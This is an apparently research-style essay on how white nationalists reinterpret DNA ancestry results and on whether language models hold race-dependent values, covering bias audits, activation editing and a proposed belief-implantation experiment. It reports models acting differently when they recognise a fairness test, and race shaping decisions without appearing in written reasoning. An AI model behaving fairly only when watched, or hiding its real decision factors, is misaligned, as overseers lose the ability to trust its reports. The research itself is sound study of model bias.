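The US white nationalist organiser John Law defined his movement's members in 2006 as non-Jewish people "of wholly European descent. No exceptions." After the violent far-right rally in Charlottesville in 2017, one commentator jokingly proposed raising money to buy DNA tests for neo-Nazis, on the assumption that they would have trouble keeping their views if their results didn't meet their own standard of ancestry.

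The sociologists Aaron Panofsky and Joan Donovan studied what happened when members of Stormfront, a white nationalist web forum, posted their results. Kampourakis and Fux summarise the findings. The sociologists analysed 639 posts from 2004 to 2016 and could identify the type of test in 153 of them. In 51 of these, the posters gave their results without expressing any hope about what they would be. The other 102 divided almost evenly:

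| Result | Posts |
|---|---|
| Confirmed what the poster already believed | 28 |
| Welcome surprise | 25 |
| Unwelcome surprise | 28 |
| Poster unsure how to interpret it | 21 |

So 53 posters had their hopes confirmed and 49 had them challenged. People with puzzling results have more reason to ask for help, so these proportions do not show how often white Americans in general would fail Law's test. *How White nationalists mobilize genetics* (Panofsky, Dasgupta and Iturriaga, 2021) cites an analysis of 23andMe customers in which only about 1.4% of European Americans had more than 2% African ancestry, so most white nationalists who take a test can expect a result they like.

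Other members usually tried to help those who had bad news. Akpan (2017) reports in *How white supremacists respond when their DNA says they're not 'white'* that the 153 posts led to 2,341 further posts, 1,260 of which (54%) offered an educational or scientific explanation. But members sometimes attacked posters with results such as 30% non-European ancestry, because they believed that nobody with that much could pass for white in person.

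### How the forum repaired a white identity

Some members rejected the tests in their replies. Some kept the classification they had used before the test, saying that a family tree was better evidence or that anyone who looked white in the mirror was white. Others accused the testing companies of belonging to a Jewish conspiracy.

In other replies, members accepted the tests but reinterpreted the results. If a test found 95% European ancestry, they might dismiss the remaining 5% as statistical error. This is sometimes reasonable. Akpan mentions identical triplets who received different proportions of British and French or German ancestry, though their DNA was practically the same. But members who celebrated a result of 100% did not usually worry that it might contain errors too.

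One woman wrote that a company had predicted an African maternal lineage, L3, for her adopted sister, who had blond hair and pale skin. Panofsky and colleagues quote several replies. One member told her not to trust such tests. Another explained, correctly, that the maternal lineages found outside Africa descend from L3, and that the DNA used to trace them is a tiny part of the genome and does not affect skin colour. He concluded that this DNA should not define anybody's race.

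Members then discussed where the boundary of whiteness should be. One was fairly tolerant of distant mixture but wanted to exclude anyone with a non-European lineage in the direct maternal or paternal line. These lineages pass down almost unchanged, while the rest of an ancestor's DNA becomes more diluted in each generation. Another member objected that the rest of the genome has far more influence on what people are like. Both were trying to save the category "white" by defining it genetically.

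Other members have proposed a minimum percentage of European ancestry, a position on a principal component plot, or several overlapping white nations with their own genetic rules. *Cracking Open the Black Box of Genetic Ancestry Testing* (Donovan, Pasquetto and Pierre) examined 3,070 posts in seventy threads and found that dissatisfied members also uploaded their DNA data to other websites, which compare it with different reference groups. An agent that weights people by ancestry cluster could likewise switch reference groups if it disliked a result.

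Members were also willing to widen the category to include people they already accepted. When a poster with dark hair wrote that he wished he were German because Hitler had ranked Germans above other Europeans, others called him a troll or an idiot. A member of Greek and Italian descent assured him that white people can have dark hair. Sutherland had done the same when he accepted Mediterranean immigrants as white but refused Thind.

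### What the forum study can show

The posts show that members revised their beliefs about genetics, the reliability of the tests and sometimes the definition of whiteness, but give no sign that the value itself changed. Paul reports in *UCLA Study* that Panofsky sees no reason to expect white nationalists to give up their racial ideology because of a test result.

That prediction seems reasonable, but the study was not designed to test it, and nobody measured the posters' attitudes before and after they took a test. Someone who left the movement after a bad result would probably not have announced it on Stormfront, so the sample may miss the people whose values changed most. The researchers also could not check whether anonymous posters had reported their results honestly.

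White nationalists are not the only people who dispute their ancestry test results. Behnamian (2026), in *Disputing your roots*, analysed 58,133 posts about ancestry testing from Reddit, YouTube and Google Play, and classified 8.6% of all posts and 19.7% of posts mentioning Greek ancestry as disputes. These are rough estimates because the classification relied on words such as "wrong", "fake" and "error", and we can't compare them directly with the Stormfront figures. But they suggest that people often reject a surprising result even without a racist ideology to protect.

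People also choose which results to adopt. Wendy Roth and Biorn Ivemark interviewed 100 American test-takers, and Kampourakis and Fux report that 36% changed their racial or ethnic identity because of a test. Among those who had identified only as white, 51.6% changed, compared with 16.7% of those who had identified only as Black. Most of those who changed added an identity and kept the old one, and they tended to choose identities that made them distinctive or had some social value. White Stormfront members and white Americans looking for a more interesting background both selected from their test results, though they wanted different ones.

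Tony McAleer, who co-founded Life After Hate to help people leave white supremacist groups, thinks that arguing about data is the wrong place to begin. He told Akpan that many members of such groups are driven by shame, and that his organisation responds with compassion. For example, the organisation might take someone who fears Muslims to spend time at an Islamic centre. This approach is close to the rule of rewinding, because it deals with the feelings that made the racial theory attractive. His experience gives his view some weight, but he offered no figures on how often the approach works.

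### A randomised trial of ancestry tests

Studies of people who buy ancestry tests cannot easily separate the effect of the test from the reasons for buying it. For example, a white nationalist may hope to prove that his ancestry is purely white, while a liberal may hope to find mixed ancestry. Roth, Yaylacı and colleagues (2020), in *Do genetic ancestry tests increase racial essentialism?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning white Americans who were willing to take a test to receive one or not.

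The final sample contained 802 people, 377 of whom took the tests. Everyone answered nine questions about race and genes at the start and again about eleven months later, roughly eight months after the test-takers received their results. The questions measured genetic essentialism, here meaning the belief that genes divide people into separate races and give those races different abilities. This is close to what Appiah calls racialism.

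On average, the tests had no detectable effect on belief in racial essences. The essentialism score fell from 0.469 to 0.463 among people who took them and rose from 0.468 to 0.473 among those who did not, and neither change was statistically significant. Of the people who took the tests, 61% learned of non-European ancestry they had not reported beforehand, but this did not significantly affect their belief either.

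Roth and colleagues then divided the participants by their knowledge of genetics. Among those with high knowledge, the score fell by 0.040 for people who took a test and by 0.015 for similar people who did not. Among those with no knowledge, it rose by 0.058 for test-takers and by 0.013 for the other group. The researchers concluded that the tests may polarise people, with each side reading the results as support for what it already believed.

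The evidence for the increase is weak, because only 21 test-takers had no knowledge, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers combined them with people who had low knowledge. The decline among people with high knowledge was more robust. But Roth and colleagues measured knowledge with just two questions, one about whether every cell contains DNA and one about how many genes humans share with mice. They also did not assign knowledge at random, so people who answered correctly may have differed in other ways, such as being more open to new ideas.

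The use of genetics on Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, gives good reason to doubt that knowing genetics is enough to weaken belief in racial essences. Some members understood maternal lineages and ancestry estimates better than most people do, and used that understanding to defend their racial categories. Such knowledge may weaken the belief mainly in people who have no strong wish to keep it.

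The trial measured a belief about race, not how much participants cared about people of other races. People with essentialist beliefs about race tend to be more prejudiced, and those who scored higher on this scale were more likely to oppose affirmative action. But these correlations do not show that lowering someone's score would change whom they trust, hire or help, especially if their racial preference is intrinsic.

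### Teaching and reading about genetics

Reading about ancestry tests may affect people differently from taking one, perhaps because a confident statement about what DNA measures is easier to absorb than a table of percentages. In an experiment that Kampourakis and Fux describe, Jo Phelan and colleagues gave some participants a text about ancestry tests, which stated that DNA measures racial ancestry and that mixed ancestry is common. These participants believed in essential racial differences about as strongly as those who had read that races are genetically real, and more strongly than those who had read that race is a social construct or had read nothing.

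School lessons can have similar effects. The education researcher Brian Donovan tested biology texts that mentioned race when discussing genetic differences, first with 43 American pupils aged about 13 or 14, and in another study with 135 pupils of about the same age or slightly older. Both studies found that such texts could strengthen the belief that races differ by nature. In the larger study, this included beliefs about differences in intelligence.

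Donovan and his colleagues later tried teaching pupils how human genetic variation is distributed, including that people of all races share most of it. Kampourakis and Fux report that this can moderate essentialist views. The lesson is much the same as Lewontin's. A pupil could learn it and stop believing that races have different natures, but still accept Spencer's five populations.

These lessons bear most directly on extrinsic preferences. To find out whether the lessons also change intrinsic preferences, researchers would need to measure what pupils do as well as what they believe. For example, they could ask pupils, before the lessons and again several months later, to divide money between strangers of different races described as equally able and honest.

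## Whether language models hold values that depend on race

Researchers can ask a language model the same question about a person thousands of times and change only the person's race, which they can't do with a judge or a member of Stormfront. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a huge amount of text and uses them to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and some employers and hospitals now use these models in decisions about people.

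Researchers disagree about whether models have values at all. For practical purposes, we can say a model has a race-indexed value if its choices depend on race consistently across many situations.

### What models say race is

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models' answers follow eliminativism, social constructionism or biological realism. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) come closest in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*. They asked versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution and concluded that ethnic groups have genetic interests and that migration erodes them. In November 2025 most models gave it between 15 and 45, but two versions of Grok gave it 70 to 75. All the models gave high scores to an accepted claim about evolution and scores near zero to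 a refuted one.

Hochman, Haslanger and Spencer could all reject the statement, since even the existence of Spencer's five populations doesn't imply that migration harms anyone. A low score therefore doesn't show which view of race a model's answers follow.

The scores also depended on whether people used a model through its website or through its API, the interface for programmers. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the statement 75 through the API, but 13 of its 15 answers on the website were 0. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score all 15 times on its website but gave 25 every time through the API.

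Training a model on another subject can also change its answers about race. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers to questions about economics. When they asked one version trained this way about Charles Murray's research, it attributed 70–80% of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people to genetic differences. The original model had dismissed the idea.

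Language models may have no single theory of race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) identifies units inside a model that are linked to Black or African American identity and make words such as "Mississippi", "Jamaica", "Nigeria" and "Jazz" more likely. Those words mix ancestry, place and culture, as ordinary talk about race does.

### How to infer an exchange rate between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out models' utility functions from their choices. They described two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

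P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the gap in utility into a probability. If the two variances add up to 1 and x's average utility is 1.15 higher than y's, the model should choose x about 87% of the time.

To compare lives, they varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two groups' outcomes have the same utility. Suppose a is 0.5 for both Japanese and American lives, and saving Japanese people has a utility 1.15 higher than saving the same number of Americans. The two outcomes then have equal utility when the number of Americans saved is e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10, times the number of Japanese people saved.

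If a were 1 instead, the same gap of 1.15 would give a rate of only about 3.2. The rate therefore depends both on how strongly the model responds to numbers and on which group it favours. A mild preference can make a model appear to value one group far more than another if the model barely distinguishes ten rescues from a hundred.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued Pakistani lives more than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives more than American lives.

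These comparisons involve countries and religions, not races. China is also poorer than the United States, and Pakistan is poorer still, so GPT-4o may have favoured people it associated with poverty. That would resemble one of Appiah's extrinsic preferences. To test for an intrinsic one, researchers would have to describe people as equally well off and vary only their race.

Tests of newer models have not filled this gap. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it ranks prominent people, companies and countries, with questions such as whose growing influence the model would welcome. It doesn't compare races or ask about saving lives. White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) does vary skin tone, among other attributes. It makes 15 models choose one of four otherwise identical people, which can reveal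 a preference but not how many lives the model would trade for one.

### Stable preference or artefact of the question

Mazeika and colleagues think such results reveal real value systems. GPT-4o's preferences hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, altered the wording or the option labels, or put the questions after long passages of code. The largest models rarely made circular choices, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. When answering open-ended questions, they chose the option with the highest inferred utility more than 60% of the time.

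In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the questions more, by having five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare 50 outcomes either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The outcomes' overall order stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and outcomes involving human lives in different regions were among the least stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another.

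We can't use that figure to work out how much GPT-4o's rate of ten to one would change, because that rate is a ratio of two numbers of people, while Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as a ratio of two utilities. The figure does show that a rate measured in one context may not hold in another.

Forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so on 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" must break the tie somehow, and may do so consistently. For example, always breaking ties alphabetically would never produce circular choices, but it wouldn't show that the model cared about the alphabet.

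Breaking ties can't explain why a model would save one Japanese person instead of five Americans. The numbers might have little effect on the model's choice, or the model might not interpret the question as being about whom to save. Mazeika and colleagues called the options "observations about the state of the world" and asked which "implied state" the model preferred. An option in which one Japanese person recovers from an illness doesn't include the deaths of five Americans. A model could treat the options as news and favour the more surprising or welcome one, even if it would save the larger number in an emergency.

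The answer format also affects how models respond. White Circle found that GPT-5.4 refused to choose a target in 86% of military scenarios when it could reply freely, but never refused when it had to fill in a structured form. Among the models that did choose, the form also made the choices less evenly distributed.

The evidence suggests that models have associations with groups that shift their forced choices in a fairly consistent direction. But the size of the effect varies too much with the question for us to treat these exchange rates as the weights in a model's utility function.

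### Hiring with realistic details

Tests that use hiring decisions avoid some of these problems, because employers do ask models to make such decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and changed the names to suggest that the applicant was Black or white, and male or female. Every request included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

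When given little other information, the models invited Black and white applicants to interview at nearly the same rate. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

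Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The language about diversity in Meta's description probably did not cause the gap, because removing it made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Race and gender never appeared in the model's written reasoning, so an employer who read only that reasoning would see no sign that either had affected the decision.

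### Editing race inside a model

Karvonen and Marks also changed how four models with publicly available weights represent race. A model turns each piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Karvonen and Marks averaged these points for text about Black people and for text about white people. The difference between the two averages, adjusted for how much each number usually varies, gives a direction, u. A point's position along u roughly indicates whether the text suggests a Black or a white person.

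They then moved every point v to the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

For example, if text about Black people had an average position of 5 and text about white people an average of 3, all of the text would now be at 4. The rest of the representation would stay the same. They made the same edit for gender.

This usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The alternative of setting everyone's position to zero severely damaged some of the models. An agent that stops believing in races faces a similar choice of default weight.

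The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned membership in a college alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks found the direction without using these colleges, so the models probably represent a Black-sounding name and a link to Howard partly in the same way. A constructionist could say both are parts of a social position, while a biological realist could say both are evidence of ancestry. The study covered only Black and white applicants, so we don't know whether one direction would be enough for more than two races.

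### Newer tests of decisions

Several studies from late 2026 find little or no difference by race. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates of Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

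Models might behave well because they recognise the test. When the applications differed only in the names, models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they ranked all the applicants equally. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of different quality. Models then mentioned such a test only about 2% of the time, and race still had no detectable effect. But the prompts were short and lacked the details about employers that had produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study, so the newer models might still show gaps in realistic settings.

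Medical decisions show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain. In their main study, none of 1,386 comparisons by race or sex was significant after correction. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients. Their results for opioid prescriptions were less precise, and their first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

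Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested five older models on 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions on average, but the differences by race were less consistent across models.

Models can still repeat racial stereotypes in other tasks. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when the texts contained names associated with Black people. All 19 rated the same sentence as less professional in African American Vernacular English than in standard American English.

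The result of a bias test can also depend on how the test signals race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, explicit labels and other cues. In 32.4% of cases, the conclusion about racial bias drawn from a single cue differed from the one drawn from the majority of cues. This may be partly because the cues correspond to different things people mean by race. A label gives someone's identity, while dialect is better evidence of where and among whom they grew up.

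An agent with one fixed weight for each race should favour the same race in every task. Language models favour Black applicants in some hiring tests, show no detectable preference in others, and rate Black people's language less favourably. These results are easier to explain as the product of many separate associations and training against discrimination than as the product of a single racial preference.

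### Whether a new belief would change how a model treats people

No published experiment seems to have changed a model's belief about what races are and then measured how it treats people. The closest evidence is a correlational study, *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024), which gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the tasks from an earlier study of 222 medical students and junior doctors. The models rated the pain of Black and white patients, then judged statements about biological differences between the races. GPT-4 accepted 9% of the false statements and Gemini Pro accepted 24%, while the students and doctors had accepted 12%.

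Overall, pain ratings did not differ significantly by race, but raters who accepted more false statements were less likely to give Black patients a high pain rating. The estimate of this association is very imprecise, and it pools the models with the humans, so the humans may account for much of it. The false beliefs were also about bodies, the kind an extrinsic racist might hold, rather than about whether races exist.

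Researchers can change a model's beliefs by writing thousands of documents that all treat a claim as true, then continuing the model's training on them. *Social Priors* (2026) uses this method to give models beliefs about their users, and studies how much the models then trust and cooperate with others. A natural next step would be to use the method to study beliefs about race.

### A proposed experiment

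An experimenter could train four copies of the same model, each on a different set of documents. One set would argue for eliminativism, one for social constructionism and one for Spencer's version of biological realism. The fourth, for comparison, would cover an unrelated dispute about classification, such as whether Pluto is a planet. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests a suitable size of about 4,600 documents per set. Its documents describe the world but never how a model behaves, so that the model can't just copy behaviour it has read about. For the same reason, the documents about race should not mention how anyone ought to treat people, or whether races differ in ability.

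The documents should be consistent and state the claim directly, since *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that these qualities matter more than realism. The experimenter would also need a set of documents with a political slant but nothing about race. Graham and colleagues' results suggest that documents defending a view could move a model towards the politics it associates with that view, which could change how the model treats people even if its belief about race had no effect.

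After training, the experimenter would check what each copy believes by asking about cases on which the views disagree, such as whether Ada's race changes when she moves from Chicago to Brazil. The experimenter should also raise these questions indirectly, within other tasks, because *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that beliefs that appeared in direct answers often failed to appear elsewhere.

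The main measurements would come before and after training. Each copy would choose whom to rescue, with "no preference" as an option, and would screen résumés with realistic details about the employer. If G is the gap in interview rates between two races, the effect of a view is:

Effect = (G after − G before) for that view − (G after − G before) for the comparison set

Suppose the gap falls from 8 points to 3 in the eliminativist copy and from 8 to 6 in the copy given the text about Pluto. The estimated effect of eliminativism is then −5 − (−2) = −3 points. If the model's weights are public, the experimenter could also check whether its representations of Black and white applicants had moved closer together along the internal direction that Karvonen and Marks edited.

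A result of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might have had no racial preference to begin with, or its new belief might have been too shallow to affect its choices. Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that training on documents works predictably when it adds new associations, but not when it has to override existing ones. Models have already been trained on a great deal of text about race, so a new belief about race may have to override existing associations.

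A second version of the experiment could avoid both problems by using invented races. The experimenter would first train a model on documents about a fictional country with two races, Northerners and Southerners, and instruct it to give Northerners' welfare twice the weight. The model would then distribute medicine and train tickets before and after reading further documents. These would report that scientists had found no such races, that officials assign people's race at the border, or that the races are two lines of descent. If the documents about officials led the model to start buying Southerners tickets across the border, it would be gaining by changing people's racial labels, as an agent with an intrinsic preference would on Ásta's account.
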